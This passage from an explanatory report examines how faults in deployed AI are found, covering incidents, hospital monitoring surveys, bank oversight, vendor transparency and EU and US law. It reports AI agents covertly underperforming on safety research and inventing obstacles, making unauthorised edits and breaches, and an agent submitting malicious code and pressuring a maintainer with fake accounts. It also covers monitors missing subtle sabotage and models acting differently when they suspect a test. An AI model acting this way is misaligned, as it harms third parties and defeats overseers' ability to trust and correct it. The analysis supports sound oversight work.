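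Outside researchers made a further incident public by documenting more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents had reportedly made to DseWiki, a German-language programming forum, starting in mid-May. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had known about the edits for weeks but had not disclosed them, because it considered the behaviour similar to cases it had already described. The Medicare breach left no public trace, but wikis usually keep a public history of edits, which may explain how outsiders could reconstruct the DseWiki incident without OpenAI's logs.

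### Matched tasks and replays

Some faults can't be seen in any single record. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To find out whether this was a pattern, OpenAI gave the model matched programming tasks, some presented as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capability research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

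OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, perhaps partly because the extra failures were hard to tell from ordinary ones. Of 1,000 graded items presented as safety research, Astra would fail about 900, but it would probably have failed about 840 of them even without that framing. A monitor reading one transcript at a time would have to tell the 60 extra failures from the 840 ordinary ones. The matched comparison avoids this problem because it measures only the difference between the two groups.

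The comparison also has limits. It shows that the way OpenAI presented the task affected the result, but not why. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts and that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, but it did not find the exact cause. OpenAI also designed the test only after staff suspected a problem with safety research in particular.

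Replay applies the same logic to a single incident. Investigators restore the situation from the log, change one detail and run the model many times to see whether its behaviour changes. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test with internet access on and safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes what happened when the institute replayed the scenario.

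The institute tested whether the model attacked because it had not understood that its target was real. It ran versions in which it told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm is not a good explanation either. The model may still not have believed what the institute told it about the target.

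The reliability of a finding of no change also depends on the number of runs. If a model attacked in 30% of runs and the added information lowered this to 20%, investigators would need about 290 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few replays can show that a behaviour is repeatable, but they can't rule out a moderate effect from the added information.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may partly be an effect of the replay itself. Replay also requires access to the same version of the model. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI deactivated the main model after the incident and closed it to research.

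Investigators can also run old transcripts through a monitor instead of a model. OpenAI did this with a system that reviews risky actions by its programming agents before they take effect. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. To show whether the system is practical, OpenAI would also need to report how often it flags harmless actions in ordinary research runs.

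### Who found the faults

The four cases with the clearest dates show how differently discovery can go.

| Case | First clear detection | Time taken | Useful records | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering ChatGPT update | Users and OpenAI's review of their feedback | About 3 days | Feedback and usage data | No test for sycophancy |
| Claude server faults | Users | 30 days until the first fault was fixed | User reports | Insensitive evaluations, privacy rules |
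| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face's automated monitor | 2 to 5 days there, 9 at OpenAI | Both companies' logs | OpenAI did not connect its alerts |
| Medicare breach | OpenAI's search of old runs | Up to 54 days, and 83 until OpenAI told Australia | Stored agent runs | No live alarm, late notice |

Monitors did not find most of these faults, which suggests that monitoring is not the main way to find faults in live systems. Excluding UK AISI's case, which is more informative about diagnosis than discovery, there are eight cases. Users noticed the problem first in four of them: the ChatGPT update, the Claude server faults, the decline in Claude Code and the deleted files. An automated monitor detected the Hugging Face break-in, staff noticed Astra's poor safety research, and a search of old records uncovered the Medicare breach. It is unclear who first noticed the wiki edits, though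 outsiders made them public.

By this count, live automated monitoring found one of the eight faults. The number rises to three if monitoring includes OpenAI's two-day review of ChatGPT feedback and its search of old runs. If early suspicions count as noticing a fault, staff could be credited with two of the cases, because some testers had doubts about the ChatGPT update before its release and an OpenAI team saw an early sign of the Hugging Face problem in May.

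Eight cases are far too few to estimate a general rate, but they show a plausible pattern. Users are good at noticing faults that spoil their own work, but they are much less likely to notice when an agent harms a stranger, because the result they asked for may look fine. The victim may notice, as Hugging Face did, or may not, as in the Medicare case. Logs and automated monitors are therefore more important for agents than the overall count suggests.

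Users may also be the first to find faults because nobody else is looking for them. Before the Mayo Clinic began systematic monitoring, it often learned from radiologists that an algorithm had failed. None of the tests for the ChatGPT update measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's reasoning monitor was not running on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. These cases are evidence that the monitoring in place was inadequate, not that monitors can't find such faults.

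Some direct evidence suggests that automated monitors can outperform staff. OpenAI uses a monitor based on GPT-5.4 to watch its internal programming agents. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that it flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, along with others that would probably have gone unnoticed. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. In the Astra case, however, staff noticed the problem and the monitors mostly failed. Monitors may be good at detecting visible acts, such as working around a restriction, but bad at detecting work that is merely worse than it should be.

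### Faults missing from the record

These cases are a biased sample, because a fault enters the record only if it is detected and published. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR observes that none of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and that routine monitoring could therefore have caught every case. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. METR also cautions that companies may have missed, or failed to report, much more severe incidents.

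Where the cases come from depends heavily on who publishes. METR's own evaluations supplied 18 of them, and companies shared two anonymously. Another 21 came from documents that Anthropic publishes with its models, and three came from OpenAI. A company that looks harder and reports more will appear to have more faults, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

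Publishing these faults is largely voluntary. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider industry has a standard for reporting misaligned behaviour that appears in training, evaluation or deployment. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the day after it recognised its own part in it, but did not mention the wiki edits until others had published them.

Finding one fault also tends to lead to the discovery of others. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* describes further breaches found during the review of the Hugging Face incident. The Medicare breach happened before the break-in but came to light after it. A rise in reported incidents during the summer of 2026 may therefore reflect more searching as well as more misbehaviour.

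If two methods look for faults independently, statisticians can estimate how many both have missed. Suppose staff report 20 faults and a monitor finds 50, with 10 on both lists. Staff have then found a fifth of the monitor's faults. If they find a fifth of all faults, the total is

20 × 50 / 10 = 100.

The two lists contain 60 different faults, so about 40 remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because conspicuous faults are likely to appear on both lists. For OpenAI's programming monitor, every staff report was also on the monitor's list, so the formula would imply that the monitor had missed nothing. The Astra case is a good reason not to believe that, though it involves a different model and different work.

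Planting faults gives a more reliable answer because the investigators know how many there are to find. A company that planted 100 harmless faults in its live systems and received alerts for 70 could estimate that its monitors miss about 30% of faults of that kind. OpenAI's plans after the break-in include regular automated probes to check whether its controls are working.

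## Surveys and interviews on who monitors and what stops them

Someone has to plant the faults, read the alerts and follow them up. OpenAI has its own security and research teams for this, but a hospital that buys its AI may have nobody. The best figures on who does the work come from US hospitals, because a national survey covers it. Most hospitals that use prediction models say they monitor them. People who work with hospital AI gave a much bleaker account in interviews, largely because researchers asked them about something more demanding.

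### What hospitals report

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses answers given from April to September 2024 to the American Hospital Association's survey on information technology. The association sends the survey to the chief executive of each US hospital, and the person who knows most about the subject, typically the chief information officer, fills it in. Among non-federal acute care hospitals, 51% responded, and the researchers weighted the answers to make them more representative.

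In the survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records. Of these hospitals, 79% reported some evaluation or monitoring after launch, but only 58% reported it for all or most of their models. Another 18% did not know whether they had done any, which leaves about 3% that reported none.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Of these, monitors all or most models |
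|---|---|---|
| Member of a hospital system | 86% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 38% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 53% |
| Customer of the leading records vendor | 90% | 63% |
| Customer of another records vendor | 50% | 49% |

The widest gap in monitoring is between independent hospitals and hospitals that belong to a health system. A system can spread the cost of a data scientist over many hospitals, which may explain part of the difference.

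In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026), Richwine, Everson and Nong used the 2025 survey to find out where hospitals get their AI. Of 2,203 hospitals, 81% used some form of AI, including generative tools such as software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Of those, 88% used tools from third-party developers, 75% used tools from their records vendor and 51% used self-developed tools. The researchers think "self-developed" mostly means a modified commercial model, for example one with the hospital's own prompts, so even hospitals using these tools may depend heavily on vendors.

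Hospitals that used AI used it for an average of about nine of the 16 purposes on the form. Richwine and colleagues give no figures on monitoring, so it is unclear whether monitoring has kept up with this growth.

The share of hospitals using predictive AI connected to their records appears to have dropped from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, probably because the survey form and the analysis changed. So many hospitals are unlikely to have abandoned their models within a year. The 2025 form asked separately about tools that were and were not connected to the records system. The 2025 analysis also counted "don't know" as not using AI, whereas the 2024 analysis left those answers out.

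### What people working with hospital AI describe

For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 experts. Ten were clinical informaticists, who work on the information systems that doctors use. The others were clinicians, computer scientists and specialists in law or ethics. Nearly all 21 discussed drift or other problems with data and models, but the researchers found no example of a well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals.

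Some hospitals had dashboards, and one informaticist's team retrained models when drift crossed a threshold. More often, monitoring was occasional. A chief medical informatics officer said that about five years earlier nobody had been monitoring anything, so the first rule was to check each model at least once a year.

Most of the declines that interviewees described were discovered by chance or through an improvised check. One computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The interviewee did not describe this system as AI, but any model using the laboratory's results would have received the same bad data.

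*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in early validation. Those who had evaluated a tool usually went back through old cases and compared the tool's results with the radiologists' reports by hand. Only one described using language software to extract the diagnoses from the reports.

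The radiologists most often complained of a lack of time and resources. One had done the monitoring without pay or recognition of the hours. Another had received no advice from the vendor on monitoring the product and no way to send feedback. Several mentioned a lack of education about AI or uncertainty over what to do. For example, drug safety has an established procedure for reporting adverse events, but one radiologist pointed out that nobody had defined an adverse event for AI.

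Some products have a button for radiologists to agree or disagree with each result. One interviewee objected that people press it more often for errors than for normal results. Suppose the AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and radiologists press the button for 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct results. The log then contains 30 disagreements and 95 agreements, an apparent error rate of 24% when the true rate is 5%. If radiologists later confirm correct results half as often, the apparent rate rises to 39%, although the AI has not changed.

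### Why the survey and the interviews seem to clash

The main reason is the survey's wording. It asked what share of models the hospital had "evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", and one of the items was "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". A hospital could count a model under this item after a single check following launch. Owens and colleagues were looking for structured, continuing maintenance. One interviewee described putting a tool into use and comparing its performance with the published figures at some later point. That person's hospital could truthfully report the tool as monitored in the survey, even though the researchers could accurately call the practice ad hoc.

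The words "or health system" also mean that if a system of ten hospitals checks a model once using pooled data, all ten can report that they have evaluated it. This may partly explain why members of systems report more monitoring than independent hospitals.

More specific questions seem to produce lower figures. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58% of 185 respondents were not comparing the accuracy of their radiology AI with the radiologist's diagnosis. Summaries of the same data can also differ depending on which figure they use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* states that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their models after launch in 2024. This appears to be the figure for all or most models, and a more favourable summary could have used the 79%.

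The survey's figures are probably too high because they are self-reported. A chief information officer may know that a policy requires monitoring without knowing whether anyone follows it. Only 55% of hospitals named a senior executive such as the chief information officer among those accountable for evaluating models, so many respondents were probably describing other people's work. Interviewees rely on memory, and those who agree to talk about AI maintenance may be unusually worried about it.

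The samples differ as well. The survey covers prediction models at thousands of hospitals, while Chow and colleagues asked about imaging tools and included Europe. Their interviewer worked for a radiology AI company and already knew nine of the 16 participants. Owens and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts and referrals, and all the participants did some academic research. Neither set of interviews can show what share of hospitals monitor their AI.

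The interviews with radiologists took place between April and June 2024, during the survey, so timing explains little of the disagreement between the two. However, most of the ten radiologists who were not monitoring had no tool in routine use, so their accounts do not contradict survey answers about what happens after launch. Owens and colleagues give no interview dates.

The evidence suggests that most hospitals with prediction models have checked at least some of them, but that far fewer measure them repeatedly and have a plan for acting on the results. The 58% probably overstates how many hospitals do this for most of their models, though some that answered "don't know" may do it too.

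### Barriers named at the NIST workshops

The barriers also exist outside hospitals. For their report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted their findings into six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What it covers | A difficulty raised |
|---|---|---|
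| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Good ground truth is scarce |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Users ignore requests for feedback |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | A system may behave differently when watched |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and rules | Rules change and vary between places |
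| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Harm spread thinly over thousands may go unseen |

A hospital that checks only a sepsis model's accuracy covers the first category, but it could miss that nurses have stopped reading the alerts, which falls under human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected this category.

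They found five groups of barriers that affect every category: a lack of trusted methods, poor visibility into systems, the pace of change, weak incentives, and shortages of money and staff. One participant said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others said that vendors added features faster than customers could work out how to monitor them, and that studies took months to get approved even when they were exempt from full ethical review. An organisation may not know which systems to monitor, because employees sometimes use AI through personal accounts.

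The workshops are more useful for identifying the range of problems than for ranking their importance, because the researchers did not measure how much monitoring each barrier prevents. In the largest workshop, 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and only about 42 as deployers or distributors, though people could choose more than one role. A group made up mainly of hospital managers might have talked more about budgets and less about standards.

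### Missing skill

"Missing expertise" can mean that nobody knows how to monitor a model, that the people who know how have no paid time to do it, that nobody is responsible for monitoring, or that the organisation has reasons not to look. Training helps with a lack of knowledge but does little for a team with no spare hours.

Sometimes the missing skill is fairly basic. *AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Its AUROC exceeded the usual standard, but the oversight committee asked how often its flags were correct and learned that most were wrong. Calculating this takes only simple counting, but someone has to know that a model with a good AUROC can still be wrong about most of the patients it flags.

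Other checks, such as separating a decline in accuracy from the effects of treatment, need a statistician. Chow and colleagues found little use of statistical monitoring among the radiologists in their study and suggest that hospital AI committees may lack the non-clinical expertise for it. The statistician also needs help from someone who can recognise when a change in the data reflects a new ward routine. IHI reports that some organisations therefore assign each model to a team of a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist.

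Hospitals also lose engineers they have trained. An informaticist told Owens and colleagues that the team could afford only junior engineers, who left for better jobs once the team had trained them. If only those engineers knew why an alarm threshold was set at its current value, their successors might have to work it out again.

### Missing time and money

Even a capable team may have no time set aside for monitoring. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes how maintaining existing models competes with a constant stream of new projects. Unlike maintenance on a model that seems to be working, a new project usually has a deadline and someone waiting for it.

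Few figures exist on how much work monitoring takes. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* gives one of the most concrete. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, or about 58 hours per model. At that rate, a hospital with nine models would need roughly 520 hours for one round of audits, which is more than a quarter of a full-time job. Stanford has unusually strong data science, so a hospital that had to learn the methods first might need longer, but a second audit of the same model should be quicker.

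The audit took 115 hours spread over eight to ten months, or about three hours a week. Shah does not explain the slow pace, but it suggests that much of the delay came from waiting or from other duties. More staff would shorten the audit only if a lack of staff was causing the delay.

Hospital budgets for this work are small. Black Book, a market research company, surveyed 182 hospital leaders in October and November 2025 for *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*. Advisory Board (2025) reports that the median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety on AI governance and safety, with 6.8% in large health systems and 2.3% in small hospitals. With a $1 million budget of this kind, a small hospital would have $23,000 for AI policies, approvals, training and monitoring combined, which would not pay for one data scientist.

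Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, found no cost estimate that other hospitals could use to set their own budgets. They cite a review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% reported operating costs. A study at three Taiwanese hospitals put the monthly operating cost of a tool for nurses' handover notes at $1,871 to $2,464, but did not directly measure the work of monitoring it. A manager relying on such figures would have better information about a tool's savings than about the cost of keeping it safe.

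The harm that monitoring can prevent is also hard to see without it. Wang and Wang describe how UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, monitored software that drafts doctors' notes. After a change to a template, the accuracy of the diagnosis codes in the notes fell from 79% to 35%. The monitoring team noticed, and UW Health redesigned the template and retrained staff. Employees of the vendor helped write the study, but the case is still a useful example of what a hospital can gain by paying for monitoring.

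### No clear owner

In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one party responsible for evaluating their models, 58% named at least three, and only 3% said nobody was responsible. Hospitals most often named special AI committees (66%), followed by heads of departments (60%), and least often named IT staff (41%).

Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement to best practice in finance, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. But that system works because each group has a different duty. If three groups each assume that another is reading the monthly figures, they provide less protection than one group that knows it must read them. The survey did not ask how hospitals divide the work, so its results can't show whether the groups have separate duties or are relying on each other to check.

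When Owens and colleagues asked who should monitor models, interviewees often named someone else. A machine learning researcher doubted that this was a researcher's job and thought hospital IT teams were too overwhelmed to do it. Another computer scientist said IT departments were "too busy keeping the lights on". A legal expert said that relying on the doctor who uses the tool was like sending every player off a football pitch except the goalkeeper. Owens and colleagues call the result a responsibility vacuum. In the Black Book survey, 33% of hospital leaders reported unclear ownership between IT, quality and compliance teams (HIT Consultant, 2025).

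Most health systems now have a committee that approves new AI, according to Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), but it is much less clear who checks the same tool 18 months after launch. Someone takes responsibility for approval because a project cannot start without it, but a missed check later on does not stop the tool from being used.

An owner also matters because each user sees only some of a tool's results. An informaticist gave the example of a tool that works badly for one group of patients. One nurse notices a bad result, another notices one months later, and each thinks it was an isolated case. The Mayo Clinic's team found its scanner problem only after someone put together a year of such reports.

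One interviewee proposed copying the rules for US hospital laboratories, which must check approved tests locally and appoint a director who is responsible for them. The director can delegate the work but not the responsibility. This would fit IHI's team of three, as long as one member is responsible for the result.

### Reasons not to look

Owens and colleagues go further and argue that some of this ignorance is strategic. A hospital that does not measure a model's errors has less to explain if a patient sues, and courts do not always hold institutions liable for harms that the institutions say they did not know about. Their interviewees knew that models drift and can be biased. One said that people admit this when pressed, but add that they don't want to be "left behind".

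That remark is good evidence that hospitals put speed before maintenance, but weaker evidence that they avoid monitoring to escape blame, because a hospital with too little money and too many projects would behave the same way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether hospitals monitor less when a finding could expose them to lawsuits, which the interviews cannot show. The distinction matters because money would help an overstretched hospital, while one that prefers not to know about problems may need a legal duty to monitor.

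A participant in the NIST workshops said vendors need customers to ask for monitoring features, because otherwise nobody will pay for them. But customers who have never seen a decline have little reason to ask. Other participants cited a lack of incentives to report incidents and competitive pressure to release products quickly.

### Banks and their regulators

Banks have long had teams that check the models used for lending and risk. In a 2026 survey by the financial industry association ProSight, 89% of institutions had these teams report to an independent control group, such as risk management. Banks have therefore gone further than many hospitals in deciding who is responsible for checking models.

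But their monitoring of newer AI is patchy. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* reports on a benchmarking study of how banks manage model risk. About half of the banks keep logs of their generative AI but use them mainly for audits or to investigate problems that have already occurred. Only one firm said that it records and reviews all prompts and outputs. Logs kept for investigations are valuable, as the Hugging Face case showed, but they cannot reveal an unsuspected fault unless someone reads them.

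Written AI policies also do not always lead to technical controls. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Governance in Financial Services*, 96% of respondents in the sector had formal AI policies, but only 53% said the policies had led to specific technical controls. In a 2025 survey reported by CIO Dive, more than half of 129 chief information and technology officers at banks named inadequate monitoring as a barrier to wider use of AI. In Wolf & Company's *Survey Results* for 2026, half of the community banks were concerned about limited expertise among their own staff.

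The survey behind American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* asked 230 bankers where their bank was least prepared, and 34% chose kill switches while 38% chose reporting failures to regulators. The title suggests that most banks cannot switch off a faulty model, but the survey does not show this, because a bank's weakest area may still be adequate. FICO, which co-produced the survey in CIO Dive, sells analytics software to banks, and Wolf & Company is an accounting firm that advises them, so both have an interest in finding problems.

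The pattern from hospitals holds only partly in banks, which have clearer owners and more policies. Few banks read their generative AI logs systematically, which suggests that naming an owner is not enough if that person lacks time or suitable methods.

Public authorities seem to be further behind. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* describes a survey in which two in ten financial regulators reported advanced use of AI, less than half the rate among the firms they supervise. This figure measures use of AI, not monitoring of it. But PYMNTS adds that authorities in emerging markets often lack both technical expertise and data infrastructure, and a regulator that lacks both would struggle to judge how well a bank monitors its AI.

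### Can automated tools replace scarce staff?

Most current monitoring is manual, and software can reduce the staff time that some of it takes. Suppose a hospital wants to compare an imaging tool's results with 1,000 radiology reports a month. If each comparison takes a person two minutes, the work takes 33 hours. Suppose instead that a language model makes the comparisons, with the error rates used earlier for a grader: it catches 80% of the tool's mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of its correct results. If the tool is wrong in 50 cases, a person has to review only about 88, which takes three hours.

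That large saving could make monitoring possible at hospitals that now do none. But ten of the 50 mistakes would go unnoticed, and someone would still have to test the language model regularly against cases checked by hand. Two of the radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues raised this concern.

Hospitals can also save time on monitoring by counting the corrections that staff already make. Wang and Wang cite a study at UCI Health in California, where clinicians made 1,804 edits to AI drafts of notes from 200 consultations, or about nine per note. A computer can count such edits every week at almost no cost. Some edits reflect billing or legal requirements rather than mistakes, so a person has to interpret any change in the count.

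Software helps much less after an alarm has gone off. As described earlier, people still do most of the configuring, investigating and responding. The warnings from Stanford's ensemble go to a radiologist, who has to take a second look. Wang and Wang point out that a dashboard cannot supply the staff time, vendor cooperation or authority needed to fix a problem. Extra alarms may even add work for a team that has no time to investigate the ones it already gets.

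Organisations also need people to choose, install and maintain the tools. IHI says that hospitals cannot yet buy ready-made software that continuously tracks performance, compares groups of patients and detects drift. Experts told KFF Health News, in the article Scientific American carried, that using AI to monitor AI would require organisations to spend even more. Shah asked of this idea, "How many more people are we going to need?"

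Automation is therefore most promising where a hospital already has someone with the time and authority to act on the results. A small hospital without such a person may gain more from sharing one with other hospitals than from buying a dashboard. Some of the European radiologists suggested that regional imaging networks could pool expertise and build common sets of test cases. Hospitals in systems are more likely to monitor their AI, which fits this idea, but they may also be richer, and they can count a check made elsewhere in the system as their own.

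## What vendors, contracts and laws let outsiders see

Even a hospital with a skilled and well-funded monitoring team can measure only what it has access to. That access depends partly on what the vendor chooses to publish, partly on the contract, and partly on the law.

### What a deployer needs from its vendor

| What the deployer needs | What it is for | What deployers get |
|---|---|---|
| Logs with inputs, outputs, times and versions | Reconstructing a fault | Varies; the FAMOS trial lost raw data that its platform deleted after 30 days |
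| Version history | Telling an update from drift | Some language model vendors offer dated, pinned versions |
| Notice of updates | Setting a new baseline in time | Often nothing; none of the four companies that Chauvin and colleagues contacted explained its suspected changes |
| Test results by patient group | Knowing which groups to check first | Often missing from public documents |
| Reports of faults at other sites | Looking for the same fault locally | Little that is public |
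| Permission to test and publish | Checking the vendor's figures and warning others | Depends on the contract |

Notice of updates is probably the easiest of these for a vendor to provide, and without it a hospital can need far more data to detect a decline in performance. Suppose an update lowers a sepsis alert's sensitivity from 60% to 50% halfway through the period that a hospital is reviewing. The hospital doesn't know about the update, so it measures about 55% over the whole period. Detecting that five-point fall takes about 760 sepsis cases. If the vendor had emailed the date of the update, staff could have looked only at patients treated after it, and about 190 cases would have been enough to detect the full ten-point fall.

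### What vendors make public

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after release. The figure matches one in a 2024 study by Muralidharan and colleagues, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. They read the FDA's public documents on 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023. About 62 of the devices (9.0%) reported a prospective study for surveillance once on the market.

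The original finding counted prospective studies, which are more demanding than the plans mentioned in the later summary, so some of the other 630 devices may have had a plan without such a study. It was also based on public summaries, which may leave out details that companies gave the FDA. The 9% is therefore better evidence of how little a hospital can find out before it buys a device than of how few companies monitor their products. The figure is also becoming outdated, because the study covers less than half of the more than 1,450 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026).

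Muralidharan and colleagues found even less information on patient groups. Only 3.6% of the approvals reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% did not report their ages. At the Boston-area hospitals, Epic's sepsis alert wrongly flagged far more sepsis-free patients over 69 than younger ones. A buyer could not anticipate such a difference from a summary that omits age.

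The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the broadest study of what developers disclose about the large models behind chatbots. It scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no items. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, compared with 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers found companies most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. Information about use and impact matters most for monitoring, because a customer can't learn from other people's experience if the vendor doesn't share it.

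Part of the 18-point fall may reflect changes to the index. The 2025 edition added items on usage data and monitoring, and it included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies also get credit for disclosing a practice, whether or not it is any good. For example, one item in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers whether a company names the program that collects web pages for training and explains how website owners can block it. OpenAI named its GPTBot crawler and pointed to its published instructions for blocking it. A company could likewise get credit for describing how it monitors its models even if the monitoring missed most faults.

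### What contracts allow

A contract can give a customer information that the vendor doesn't publish. Most such contracts are confidential, so it is hard to know how many let the customer audit the product. Terms that restrict customers are better documented.

Some software licences forbid customers from publishing test results without the vendor's permission. Engineers call such a term a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose published comparison of databases in the 1980s displeased Oracle. In 2009, Koppel and Kreda described contracts for health record systems that protected vendors from liability even for faults the vendors knew about, and secrecy clauses that kept customers from telling one another about problems.

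US law has since restricted such secrecy. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, developers of certified health record software may not stop customers from discussing its security, its usability or their experience with it, with limited exceptions. The rule probably protects most of what a hospital would want to say about an alert built into its record system, but it doesn't bind a company whose only product is an uncertified stand-alone imaging tool.

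Users of hosted language models usually accept standard terms instead of negotiating. Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that terms written to prevent misuse also discourage honest safety research. A researcher who checks whether a model will give dangerous instructions has to send the same prompts as someone who wants the instructions, so the vendor may suspend the researcher's account. The paper proposed that companies promise not to punish research done in good faith. Vendors also sign individual agreements with testers they choose. OpenAI describes the confidentiality and publication terms for its testers in *strengthening safety with external testing*.

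European banks have a stronger position because the law sets some of their contract terms. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required contracts for technology that supports a bank's critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. A community hospital must negotiate for these rights itself, often with a vendor it already depends on for its patient records.

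The hospital could start with terms the vendor can easily meet. It could ask for notice of updates, and for a few weeks in which the old and new versions both score the same patients, so that differences between one month's patients and the next don't obscure the update's effect. It could also ask the vendor to keep logs for longer than it takes to learn the outcomes. If a model predicts events over 90 days and staff need another 30 days to review the charts, a log that the vendor deletes after 30 days will be gone before anyone knows which predictions were wrong. The contract could also let the hospital publish its results after giving the vendor a fixed time to correct errors.

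### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides monitoring duties for high-risk systems between the vendor, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. High-risk systems include AI for hiring or credit scoring and many medical devices.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to its instructions, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, suspend use if there is a serious risk, and report risks and serious incidents |
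| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some other cases |

In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but they also concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect until the rules defining those systems apply.

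Even then, the duties will leave gaps. A hospital has to keep only the logs it controls, and if the vendor hosts the system, the vendor may control most of them. Article 72 requires the vendor to analyse performance data that deployers may provide, but it doesn't require a hospital to send its patients' outcomes. Both could therefore comply even if the vendor holds the logs, the hospital holds the outcomes, and nobody compares the two.

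The deadlines in Article 73 also depend on someone noticing the incident, since the 15 days run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of it. A deadline would help with delays like OpenAI's in telling Australia about the Medicare breach, but not with the weeks before anyone at OpenAI had recognised the breach. For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights, because separate EU device rules already require reports of injuries and deaths.

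Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. A hospital that rents such a model doesn't automatically receive these reports.

### Who is responsible in the United States

No single US body oversees hospital AI from development through years of use, and Conteh and colleagues describe how the work is divided. The FDA reviews AI devices before they reach the market. ONC, the federal health technology office, certifies health record software and requires disclosures about its prediction tools. The agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, influences hospitals through payments and quality rules. Privacy law covers patients' data, and the Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive claims. From 22 studies and a review of federal rules, Conteh and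 colleagues conclude that monitoring after approval is one of four main gaps.

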